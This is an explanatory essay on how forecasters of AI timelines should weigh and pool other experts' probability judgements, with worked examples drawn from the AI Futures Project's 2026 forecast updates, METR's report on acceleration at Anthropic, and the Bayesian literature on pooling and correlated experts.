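# Tracing and weighting a forecaster's reliance on other experts, and auditing AI timeline forecasts

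## What a forecaster takes from other people's forecasts

People who forecast when advanced AI will arrive use measurements of current systems, models that extrapolate those measurements, and the expectations of other informed people. Other people's expectations are hard to use. A forecaster learns something from hearing that a respected engineer expects some capability by 2028, but it is hard to say how much, or whether a second engineer who agrees adds anything. A year later, it is also hard to tell whether the remark changed the forecast.

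Much of the public record on AI comes from the AI Futures Project, a small American research group. An online profile, *AI Futures Project*, describes it as a nonprofit funded by donations and grants that runs tabletop exercises based on its scenarios. Its best-known scenario, AI 2027, appeared in April 2025 with Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, as lead author. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, outlines the scenario: in 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research itself, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The group has since built a quantitative model of AI progress, which it uses to revise its forecasts regularly. In February 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland estimated that the quantities they had predicted were advancing at roughly 65% of the scenario's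 pace. They later added a preliminary correction to about 75% (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*).

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project announced shorter timelines in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo moved his median date for a milestone called Automated Coder (AC) from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. AC is the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) applies the same test to the leading AI company. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for a more distant milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), also moved about a year and a half earlier. A TED-AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and is what the group means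 by "AGI" in its tables.

The group gave numbers for most of its reasons. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, had published a faster trend, and the two forecasters cut their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the length of task that an AI must complete 80% of the time to qualify as AC, from three years of human work to one. The group gave no number for its final reason, which was that some AI company researchers it respects kept saying, in public and in private, that automated AI research was coming soon, sooner than the group itself thought. The group did not put much weight on this, since many other researchers expect longer timelines, but "it does count for something". It argued in a footnote that if nobody at the AI companies thought AC possible by 2029, that would be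 a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some researchers do expect it must be some evidence in favour. The post doesn't give enough information to work out how many months of Kokotajlo's year and a half came from those researchers.

### What a timeline forecast contains

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. Here is an invented one for AC.

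| AC arrives in | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 15% | 21% |
| 2029 | 10% | 31% |
| 2030 | 9% | 40% |
| 2031 | 8% | 48% |
| 2032 | 7% | 55% |
| 2033–2040 | 25% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | 100% |

The mode, or most probable year, is 2028. The median, the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, falls in 2032. The probability of AC by the end of 2030 is 40%, but if "by 2030" is taken to mean "before 2030 begins", it is 31%. A forecaster with this distribution could therefore truthfully answer "2028", "2032" or "probably not by 2030".

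The mode comes before the median because AC can't arrive in the past but could arrive very late, which gives the distribution a long right tail. Replying to a reader on its blog, the AI Futures Project added that, for AI specifically, computing power and the research workforce will grow more slowly in later years, so if AC doesn't arrive early, the remaining probability spreads over many more years.

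In January 2026, newspapers including The Guardian, The Independent and the Daily Mirror compared the AI Futures Project's old modal year with a date from its new model, as the group complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The new date came from a single run of the model on the website, with every parameter set to its median value. It was neither a mode nor a proper median, since such a run can give a noticeably different result from the median of many random runs. The articles also credited the result to Kokotajlo, although the parameters were Lifland's. The group conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

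The confusion arose because Kokotajlo's median changed while the scenario was being written. Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the writing started. By the time the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved to 2028, and in January 2026 it was December 2030. A like-for-like comparison therefore starts from 2028. Anyone who borrows a date from another forecaster needs to know whose it is, which milestone it refers to and which statistic it reports.

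Odds are often handier than percentages for combining forecasts. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In the table, AC by the end of 2030 has a probability of 40%, so its odds are 0.40/0.60, or 2 to 3. AC by the end of 2040 has a probability of 80%, so its odds are 0.80/0.20, or 4 to 1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again. Equal steps in percentage points can multiply the odds by different amounts. Going from 40% to 50% multiplies them by 1.5, while going from 80% to 90% multiplies them by 2.25. Evidence multiplies the odds, so the second step takes stronger evidence.

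### Independent impressions

A forecaster's independent impression is what they would believe if they gave no weight to the mere fact that other people believe something. Their all-things-considered forecast is the one they reach after making every adjustment, including those for model output and other people's views.

The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Independent impression* traces the idea to the blog Overcoming Bias, where a reader, Rolf Nelson, complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before it took in everyone else's. Hal Finney wrote a post asking for names, and Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression". In 2009 Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk urged LessWrong readers to separate "individual impressions", which rest only on evidence they had verified themselves, from "beliefs", which also include evidence from other people's impressions. Little more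 happened with the idea until about 2017, when Katja Grace used the distinction in several posts and Gregory Lewis arrived at an equivalent one, between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

Salamon and Rayhawk's version is stricter than current usage because it counts only evidence the forecaster has personally verified. Hardly any forecaster reruns METR's tests, so their version would exclude METR's doubling time from nearly everyone's impression. Current usage includes other people's data and reasons, as far as the forecaster knows them, and excludes only the bare fact that they hold a view. The boundary is still soft, because evidence can be more or less indirect. Robin Hanson raised this objection in 2009, asking which person has an impression and which a belief if he has just looked something up in an encyclopedia and someone else dimly remembers looking it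 up long ago.

The AI Futures Project uses "all-things-considered" for its forecasts of what will happen, including adjustments on top of its models. Those adjustments need not draw on other people's views. In January 2026, for example, Lifland put TED-AI a year and a half earlier than the model did, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. That adjustment is his own judgement about a gap in the model, so it belongs in his independent impression. The difference between a model's output and the published forecast therefore does not measure how much the forecaster deferred to others.

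Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved from 2038 in January 2024 to 2035 in the middle of that year. He later wrote that he had forgotten why, but thought it was at least partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". If he had recorded an independent impression alongside each forecast, we could estimate roughly how much of the three-year shift came from the people around him.

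Decisions should normally rest on the all-things-considered forecast, since it draws on the most information. The independent impression is more useful to other forecasters, because they can add it to their own without counting a third person's opinion twice. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few people who quote AI timelines had formed their own view, and that everyone was updating on everyone else when the underlying knowledge came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". He asked people to say plainly when they are deferring, for instance that they simply defer to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had written a long report on the question, because she seems to have thought about it most.

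A survey attached to that post gives some idea of who the ten might be. In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) reported that 91 forum users had named the three people they deferred to most, in order. The two most common answers were Cotra and the respondents themselves, each given at least twice as often as any other. Kokotajlo was in the next group, with Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. The respondents chose to take part, and a reader pointed out that people may like to claim a view of their own. Clarke also encountered Hanson's difficulty of deciding how much effort someone must spend on an argument before the result is an independent impression. Respondents may have used different thresholds.

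### Three meanings of "deference"

In general, deference means changing a probability because of what someone else believes, apart from the reasons they give. Aaron Mai, commenting on Clarke's post, noted that people use the word for at least three procedures that can give different answers. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of AC by 2035 at 90%, and an engineer she trusts puts it at 70%.

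If she adopts the engineer's probability, she says 70%. If she moves part of the way towards it from her own 90%, she might say 80%. If she treats the 70% as evidence, she has to ask how the engineer arrived at it. Suppose the engineer started out undecided and reached 70% after seeing test results that the forecaster has not seen. Those results favour AC by 2035, so she should go above 90%. But if the engineer is an enthusiast who usually says 95%, the 70% is evidence against AC by 2035, and she should go below 90%.

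Geoffrey Miller, in the same discussion, also described what he called anti-deference. If AI safety researchers dismiss the critic Gary Marcus, his scepticism about deep learning might make them expect AGI even sooner. This would make sense only if Marcus were more likely to voice such doubts when AGI was close. Miller thought the habit could be tribal and irrational.

In the April update, the group clearly did not adopt the company researchers' dates, but it is hard to tell whether it moved towards them or counted the researchers' view as evidence. The researchers expected automated research sooner than the group did, so both procedures pointed to earlier dates. The choice between them would matter a good deal if the researchers had been slightly less bullish than the group. Moving towards their dates could then have lengthened the group's timelines, while counting their view as evidence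 could have shortened them.

### Beliefs, arguments and redacted evidence

An engineer who says "AC by 2028, because our agents now finish week-long tasks" is giving both a belief and an argument for it. A forum user called Emrik, also commenting on Clarke's post, doubted that listeners manage to take the argument and ignore the belief, though in principle they can. In Emrik's view, people think they are updating on the technical reasons when they are mostly using those reasons as an excuse to defer, and what they take for technical evidence is nearly always, to some degree, "disguised testimonial evidence". The arguments have also been filtered, since the speaker may have left out counterarguments and the listener may have sought out the speaker for his known views. Clarke replied that he had made the mistake many times.

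How well a listener can judge an expert's argument separately from the expert's belief depends on what the listener can check. Someone who can refit METR's published trend can accept or reject the doubling time on that basis, and METR's confidence then matters only as a hint that the refit went wrong. Someone who cannot see the week-long tasks has to rely on the engineer's competence and honesty. The engineer's argument still helps a little because it is coherent, but its main premise depends on the engineer's word.

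The AI Futures Project's newest forecast depends heavily on a premise of this sort. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave METR access to internal data and staff for its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check,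 but said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive model-based forecast from August, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%. All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. That milestone is roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving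 before 2028, which supersedes the April medians. They name METR's report as the biggest single source of the change.

The group describes its extrapolations, so a reader can follow and dispute every step from the factor of 1.7 to the year 2027. For the factor itself, readers largely depend on METR's word, though it enters the calculation like any other measurement. METR did list which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what they are taking on trust. It also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so full access might not have settled the matter.

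The same report hardly changed some other readers' forecasts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI), made only minor updates because he had already made major ones. He argued that people inside the labs had been saying for some time that their private information pointed to short timelines, and that anyone surprised by METR's finding had given them too little credit. He may be right, depending on how much credit the insiders had earned by then. His reaction shows that, for him, METR's finding largely repeated what the insiders had already said, so a forecaster who updated fully on both would have updated too far.

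Handling such statements well takes four steps: weighing them, correcting for shared evidence, tracing their influence, and recording the update. For the April update, the forecaster first decides how far the company researchers' expectations should shift the odds of AC by a given date. The forecaster then corrects for shared evidence, because researchers at one company see the same internal models and talk to each other. Once the forecast has moved, the forecaster estimates how much of Kokotajlo's year-and-a-half change came from those researchers and how much from METR's doubling time. The last step is to write down the inputs, the size of each change, and the reasons, with a date, while the forecaster still remembers them.

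## How far one expert's probability should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of AC by the end of 2029 at 30%, and an expert she trusts tells her he puts it at 20%. In *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, Morris (1974) presented what he called the first theory of such cases wholly consistent with the Bayesian view, which takes probabilities to be a person's degrees of belief. In his framework, the decision maker writes down what she knows about the expert, then uses Bayes' rule to combine his opinion with her own. She treats his opinion as evidence, and what it implies depends on how his opinions tend to relate to the truth.

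In odds form the rule is:

new odds = old odds × (probability that he says 20% if AC arrives by then) ÷ (probability that he says 20% if it doesn't)

The last two terms make up the likelihood ratio of his statement. At 30%, the forecaster's odds are 3 to 7. If she thinks he is half as likely to say 20% when AC is coming by 2029 as when it isn't, the ratio is 1/2, her odds become 3 to 14, and her probability drops to about 18%. If he would be equally likely to say it either way, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 30%, however distinguished he is. The rule doesn't require her to finish between 20% and 30%, or even to move towards him.

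The review *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* calls this the supra-Bayesian procedure. It is hard to carry out because the forecaster needs a view in advance about everything the expert might say. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) calculates that, with two yes-or-no questions and one other person who answers only in multiples of 25%, the forecaster must assign probabilities to 140 combinations. With two other people who answer in multiples of 10%, there are more than 300,000. Often she has no such views, for instance when the expert is a professor she met a minute ago. Pooling rules are shortcuts for these situations. By the mid-1980s the literature was large enough that *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) sorted the solutions into a taxonomy.

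### Three pooling rules

A linear pool is a weighted average. If the forecaster's probability is p, the expert's is q, and she gives him weight w, then:

new probability = (1 − w) × p + w × q

If a forecaster's own probability is 30% and an expert's is 20%, giving the expert a weight of 0.25 moves the forecast to 27.5%. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes this kind of weighted average, called a linear pool, as the prevalent and usually preferred way to combine whole probability distributions.

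The main objection to averaging is that an average can never lie outside the range of the opinions averaged. Easwaran and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97% confident of a drug dose, and an equally qualified colleague who worked it out separately is 96% confident of the same dose. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence slightly, even though her colleague's conclusion supports her own. The result of repeated averaging also depends on the order of conversations. Someone at 30% who averages equally with a person at 50% and then with one at 80% ends at 60%, but she ends at 52.5% if she meets them in the opposite order.

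Defenders of averaging can fix the order problem by keeping a running average over everyone consulted, although a forecaster must then remember how many people have already influenced each of her beliefs. They can reply to the doctor case that it assumes the doctor and the colleague calculated separately. If the colleague had only read the doctor's notes, her 96% would add very little, and an average close to 97% would be about right.

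A logarithmic pool averages on the scale of odds, with the weights as exponents:

new odds = (her odds)^(1 − w) × (his odds)^w

With the same weight of 0.25, the logarithmic pool gives 27.2% in the example, so the choice of average hardly matters here. The results differ more when someone is nearly certain. If the expert says 1% instead of 20%, the linear pool gives 22.8% and the logarithmic pool 14.4%. If he says exactly 0%, the logarithmic pool gives 0%, whatever anyone else thinks. The usual complaint about the logarithmic pool is that it gives one expert this veto. A forecaster can reply that nobody has strong enough evidence to put the probability of AC by 2029 at exactly zero, and treat the expert's 0% as a very small number.

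Easwaran and colleagues argue that a forecaster should always give her own opinion an exponent of exactly 1, but the logarithmic pool gives hers an exponent of 0.75, so she discounts her own evidence just because someone else has given an opinion. The discount makes sense if both are relying on the same evidence. Suppose both have read a test result that doubles the odds of AC. Multiplying their odds would count the result twice and quadruple the odds. In the pool the exponents add up to 1, so the odds only double.

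Multiplication of odds drops the averaging altogether:

new odds = her odds × his odds

In probabilities this is pq ÷ (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)), which for 30% and 20% is 0.06 ÷ 0.62, or 9.7%. Morris proved a rule of this kind in his 1977 sequel, *Combining Expert Judgments*. In his model, a decision maker should multiply a calibrated expert's assessment by her own and rescale the result to add up to one. Easwaran and colleagues call their version Upco, for "updating on the credences of others", and trace the two-person formula to George Boole in 1857.

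They show which beliefs about the expert would justify it. Suppose he rounds to the nearest 10%, and his chance of giving any answer is proportional to that answer if the claim is true and to 100% minus that answer if it is false. He then says "20%" with probability 2/55 if AC is coming by 2029 and 8/55 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1/4, the same as his own odds. On this reading, both people have found evidence against AC by 2029, and their combined evidence is stronger than either's alone. The same rule brings the two doctors' combined probability to 99.9%.

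Multiplying in each expert's odds goes wrong when the experts' opinions overlap. If two experts at 60% talk to each other and both move to 69%, a third person who multiplies in both of their new odds counts each original opinion twice. Easwaran and colleagues correct for this by raising each expert's odds to the power of one half. They leave open how to handle partial overlap, which is the usual case among AI forecasters.

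### How 30% and 20% can make 49%

Multiplication also treats 50% as neutral. An expert who says 50% leaves the forecaster's probability unchanged, and any lower answer reduces it. This suits a question on which an uninformed person would be undecided, but not AC by the end of 2029 if an informed person would have said 10% before looking at the latest evidence. An expert who started at 10% and now says 20% has become more confident in the claim, yet multiplication would count that 20% against it.

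Easwaran and colleagues handle this by moving what they call the break-even point, the answer that carries no information. Their illustration is a group planning a beach day in Southern California, where everyone knows that four days in five are sunny. A friend who says "80% chance of sun" has told the others nothing new. To find out what he has learned, they divide his odds by the odds they all began with:

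new odds = her odds × (his odds ÷ odds of the shared prior)

A prior of 10% has odds of 1/9. The expert's 20% has odds of 1/4, so his own evidence must have multiplied his odds by 9/4, or 2.25. The forecaster went from 10% to 30%, which has odds of 3/7, so her evidence multiplied her odds by 27/7, or about 3.9. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, she can apply both to the prior, which gives odds of 1/9 × 27/7 × 9/4 = 27/28, or a probability of about 49%. This is higher than both his 20% and her 30%.

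The calculations all use the same two stated numbers but differ in which answer from this expert she would have found uninformative, and therefore in the likelihood ratio of his "20%".

| Neutral answer | Likelihood ratio of "20%" | Her new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 9.7% |
| 30% | 0.58 | 20% |
| 22% | 0.89 | 27.5% |
| 20% | 1 | 30% |
| 10% | 2.25 | 49% |

The 30% row is the case of complete deference. If the expert knows everything the forecaster knows and has since learned more, her own 30% is the right neutral answer and she should adopt his 20%. The 22% row gives the same result as a linear pool in which his forecast has a weight of 0.25. A forecaster who averages this way in effect treats the expert's statement as very weak evidence against AC, with a likelihood ratio of 0.89. That might be a fair judgement of him, but the weight doesn't show how she reached it.

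The 49% depends heavily on the shared prior of 10%. A prior of 5% gives 67%, and one of 15% gives 38%. AC has never happened and has no agreed prior, so a forecaster who divides one out can move her answer by about 30 points with a choice she may have made in a few seconds. The figure also depends on her and the expert having seen different evidence. If both rose from 10% because they had read the same METR chart, she has learned almost nothing from him. She can find out a good deal by asking him what probability he would have given before he saw the evidence she hasn't seen.

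A commenter on Clarke's post about deference proposed a survey that would give people a claim, show them someone else's probability for it, and compare their reaction with the product of the odds, which the commenter treated as the rational ideal. The commenter limited this to people with no earlier evidence about the claim, which excludes almost everyone who follows AI timelines.

### Forecasts spread over many years

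A timeline forecast covers many possible dates, and multiplying probabilities can give different answers depending on how the forecaster groups those dates. Suppose she and the expert both give a probability of 1/2 to AC before 2029, 1/3 to 2029–2032 and 1/6 to anything later. If she multiplies their probabilities for each of the three periods and rescales, the probability of 2029–2032 falls from 33% to 29%. If she does the same with only two outcomes, AC arriving in 2029–2032 or not, it falls to 20%. A linear pool leaves it at 33% in both cases.

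Averaging has the advantage that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities people gave to that event. McConway and Wagner proved independently in the early 1980s that weighted averages are the only rules with this property. Easwaran and colleagues reply that a good rule shouldn't have it. Suppose two spectators at a race between horses A, B and C each have strong, separate evidence that B beat C. When they learn each other's probabilities, both should become surer that B won, and once C has almost no probability left, the extra probability for B has to come from A. That should happen even if both gave A exactly one third beforehand.

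Their reply is convincing for the race, but it leaves open which periods a forecaster should use. A single year is a particularly bad choice for the yes-or-no version. Easwaran and colleagues imagine someone who has no idea when Bob's birthday is until Alice says it is either 8 or 9 April, with a 50% chance of each. If this person considers only whether it is 8 April, and treats 50% as neutral, they learn nothing and stay at 1 in 365. An engineer who gives 50% to AC arriving in 2028 is also making a strong claim, and the forecaster needs to compare that 50% with how she would spread her probability over all the years.

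It can also be better to pool opinions about what drives the date than about the date itself. Easwaran and colleagues describe a coin that is either fair or lands heads two times in three. Two people each put heads at 60%, and multiplying their odds gives 69%, although both know that heads can't be likelier than 67%. Their evidence was about which coin it is, so they should multiply their odds on that instead, which puts heads at about 62% (the paper prints 63%, apparently a slip). Pettigrew and Weisberg explain in *Updating on the evidence of others* why multiplying suits this sort of hypothesis. When opinions are about objective chances, as the philosopher Franz Dietrich had shown, multiplying in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. In *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, Pettigrew and Weisberg argue that multiplying is specially suited to stand in for full Bayesian updating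 in such cases.

For AC, the pace of progress might play the role of the coin's bias. Suppose the forecaster thinks the current fast trend has a 50% chance of continuing, and that AC by the end of 2029 has a 50% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Her overall probability of AC by then is 30%. A company engineer tells her that he is 80% sure the trend will continue. If she takes 50% as his neutral answer, she moves to 80% on the trend, and her probability of AC rises to 42%. Engineers who know only about the trend could not move her probability of AC above 50%, however many she asked, because 50% is her probability if the trend is certain to continue.

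### The company researchers of April 2026

In a footnote to its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project counted the mere existence of company researchers who expect AC by 2029 as some evidence for that timeline, since their absence would have been a reason for doubt. This reasoning is sound, because if the absence of an observation would lower a probability, its presence must raise it. But the two effects can differ greatly in size.

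Suppose the probability that at least one company researcher expects AC by 2029 is 0.99 if AC really is near and 0.90 if it isn't, and that the forecaster starts at 30%. All three numbers are invented. If she learns that some researcher expects it, the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and her probability rises to 32%. If she learns that none does, the ratio is 0.01/0.10, or 0.1, and her probability falls to 4%. The first answer can't move her far because she should already have been about 93% sure of hearing it. Weighted by how likely each answer was, the two results average back to 30%.

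A large workforce makes the 0.90 easy to reach. If AC is far off and each of 230 researchers still has a 1% chance of expecting it soon, the probability that at least one of them does is 90%, assuming they form their views independently. The leading companies employ many more researchers than that.

The post referred more narrowly to researchers the group respects. Suppose there are ten of these and, if AC isn't near, each has a 10% chance of expecting it anyway. The probability that at least one does is then 65%, and hearing from one who expects it raises a 30% forecast to about 39%. The group's description of the evidence, "far from conclusive", fits either figure. The post would have been more useful if it had said how many researchers the group respects and how many of them expect AC by 2029. Seven out of ten would be much stronger evidence than one out of ten, but the footnote's argument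 applies equally to both.

The group added that these researchers were "doubling down" and had not walked back their predictions. If a forecaster has already counted a prediction, hearing it again from the same person is evidence only to the extent that he might have said something else. Suppose that after several months of new internal results, a researcher would stand by his prediction with probability 0.95 if AC is near and 0.80 if it isn't. Standing by it has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which would raise the forecaster's probability from 32% to 36%. A retraction would have a ratio of 0.25 and lower it to about 11%. If the researcher is too proud or too publicly committed to retract, the 0.80 rises towards 0.95 and the repetition provides little or no evidence.

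"Doubling down" can also mean that the expert has become more confident. If he goes from 60% to 75%, his odds rise from 1.5 to 3, so by his own estimate the new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2. A forecaster who has already counted the 60%, and trusts his estimate, should multiply her odds by 2. If she multiplies by 3, she counts the 60% twice.

She should also check whether the researcher has kept the same date or the same number of years away. If he said "2028" in 2025 and still says "2028", he has kept his date through a year in which progress could have fallen short of it. If he said "three years away" in 2025 and says the same in 2026, he has moved his date back by a year, though he may sound just as insistent. The post didn't report the researchers' dates, so a reader can't tell which they did. The private conversations make it less likely that the public statements were for show,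 but they still consist of the same people reporting the same belief.

### Turning "we expect" into a probability

Many influential statements about AI timelines give no probability. In March 2025, Anthropic sent recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and wrote in a post about them that it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, tried to turn this statement into a forecast that could be proved wrong.

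Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described the milestone, powerful AI, as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and available in millions of copies. The author inferred that such a system could do nearly all AI research and development without human help. It could also do nearly all the remote scientific work of most companies, taken one at a time, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. The author read the predicted date, "early 2027", as the first third of the year, or charitably the first half. If AI obviously couldn't do any of these things by July 2027, the prediction would have failed.

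The probability was harder to determine because Anthropic's documents were inconsistent. The post about the recommendations said "we expect" and credited the view to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay said only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. The submission to OSTP said that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also that someone would build the technology during the current administration. The author read "we expect" as more than 50%, "could" as perhaps 25%, and the claim about the current administration as maybe 80% by January 2029. He settled on about 50% for early 2027.

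The choice of reading matters a good deal. Taking "expect" literally gives a probability of 50%, or even odds, while going by "could" gives 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. A forecaster who multiplies odds will therefore end up with odds three times as high under the first reading. In a linear pool that gives the expert a weight of 0.25, the choice moves her forecast by about 6 points. Redwood's 50% is a reasonable compromise, but it is one reader's judgment, so anyone who uses it should also give the range of 25% to 50%.

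With Bayes' rule, the forecaster doesn't need to translate Anthropic's wording into a probability. She can instead estimate how much more likely Anthropic would have been to publish those words if powerful AI were close than if it weren't. Anthropic credited its strongest wording to an essay that doesn't contain it, which suggests loose drafting. It also wrote "could" in one document and "expect" in another, apparently about the same belief, so she has little reason to treat "expect" as much stronger evidence.

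The weight this forecast deserves also depends on who holds it. Redwood Research attributed it to Amodei, to co-founder Jack Clark and to Anthropic as an institution. It knew of nobody else at the company with timelines that short, though many people there had timelines only somewhat longer. A forecaster who takes "Anthropic expects" to mean that hundreds of researchers agree has misjudged the evidence, which is the view of two senior people.

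The author himself gave the prediction about 6%, mainly because it required progress far above the measured trends. He said in advance that he would raise this to maybe 15% if, by June 2026, AI was making research engineers at the companies about three times as productive and usually completing tasks that take several weeks. That would raise the odds from about 0.064 to 0.18, so he implicitly published a likelihood ratio of nearly 3 before the evidence came in, which few forecasters do.

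Anthropic's deadline had not yet passed in October 2026. The 6% estimate is no longer worth adopting, because it predates METR's finding that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. The author's interpretation of what Anthropic had claimed doesn't depend on that finding, so it is still usable.

### Inside knowledge, incentives and selection

Company researchers see models and experiments that outsiders don't, which is the best reason to give their statements a high likelihood ratio. If unreleased systems were failing at long tasks, the researchers would know, and fewer of them would say that AC is near. But an outsider should defer to them completely only if they also know everything she knows. Researchers who focus on one company's training runs may never have studied how earlier forecasts of automation turned out, or how long the last stages of a technology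 usually take.

Inside knowledge also covers some questions better than others. Easwaran and colleagues describe a hiker who discusses a distant tree with the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. The hiker assumes he can tell a broad-leaved tree from a conifer, so she uses his opinion on that and ignores what he says about the species. Similarly, a researcher may know whether next quarter's model can work unattended for a week, but have no better idea than anyone else whether a company could do without its human engineers by 2029. The forecaster can rely on his judgment of the model and estimate the date herself.

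An expert's incentives matter because they can change his neutral answer. Suppose a forecaster at 90% on AC by 2035 hears 70% from an engineer. If the engineer's neutral answer is 50%, the forecaster should go up to about 95%. If the engineer owns shares in an AI company, talks to investors and would have said 95% without any informative evidence, the forecaster should drop to about 53%. Easwaran and colleagues make the same correction for a basketball fan who is always optimistic about his own team. In practice, the forecaster has to guess how optimistic the expert usually is, most obviously from the expert's track record.

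The direction of an incentive isn't always clear. A company may gain from predicting short timelines when it raises money or wants the government to take its recommendations seriously, but may prefer to predict longer ones when regulators are considering strict rules. A statement that goes against the speaker's interest at the time deserves a higher likelihood ratio, because the speaker is less likely to have made it for a reason other than believing it.

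Researchers at AI companies are partly selected for their timelines, because people who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to join a company trying to build it, and those who lose that expectation have more reason to leave. Suppose that without this selection, a researcher would say "soon" with probability 0.7 if AC is near and 0.3 if it isn't. One such statement has a likelihood ratio of 2.3 and raises a 30% forecast that AC is near to 50%. Now suppose that 40% of a company's researchers joined because they were already convinced, and would say "soon" whether or not AC is near. The probabilities that a researcher there says "soon" become 0.82 if AC is near and 0.58 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1.4 and the same statement raises the 30% forecast only to 38%.

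If a researcher at the same company says "not soon", selection doesn't weaken his statement as evidence. The convinced 40% never say it, so he comes from the other 60%, and the likelihood ratio is 3/7 either way. One such statement lowers a 30% probability to about 16%. The AI Futures Project mentioned in April that many other researchers had longer timelines than the ones it was citing. If some of those researchers also work at AI companies, each should move the forecast more than each colleague who was doubling down on a shorter timeline.

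## Counting experts who share the same evidence

After updating on one expert, a forecaster can repeat the calculation for a second only if the second has evidence that the first lacks. Ten engineers at one company see the same unreleased models and the same METR chart. If these mislead one engineer, they will probably mislead the other nine. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, called the effective number of experts.

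### The effective number of experts

Suppose n experts each estimate the year in which AC will arrive. Their errors average out at zero in the long run, and each expert's errors have the same variance, σ² (the average squared error). Any two experts' errors have a correlation of r, which is 0 if one expert's error reveals nothing about the other's and 1 if they always make the same error. The average of the n estimates then has an error variance of:

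[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] ÷ n² = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The first term comes from each expert's own error, and the second from the n(n − 1) ways of pairing one expert with another. The average of m independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation | 2 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
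|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If experts' errors have correlation r, then any number of experts counts as at most 1/r independent ones. Each expert's error has variance σ², made up of a shared part with variance rσ² and a private part with variance (1 − r)σ². Averaging more experts reduces the private part but not the shared part. If one expert is typically wrong by four years, the average of ten independent experts is typically wrong by 1.3 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by 3.6 years, and adding another thousand experts would barely improve it.

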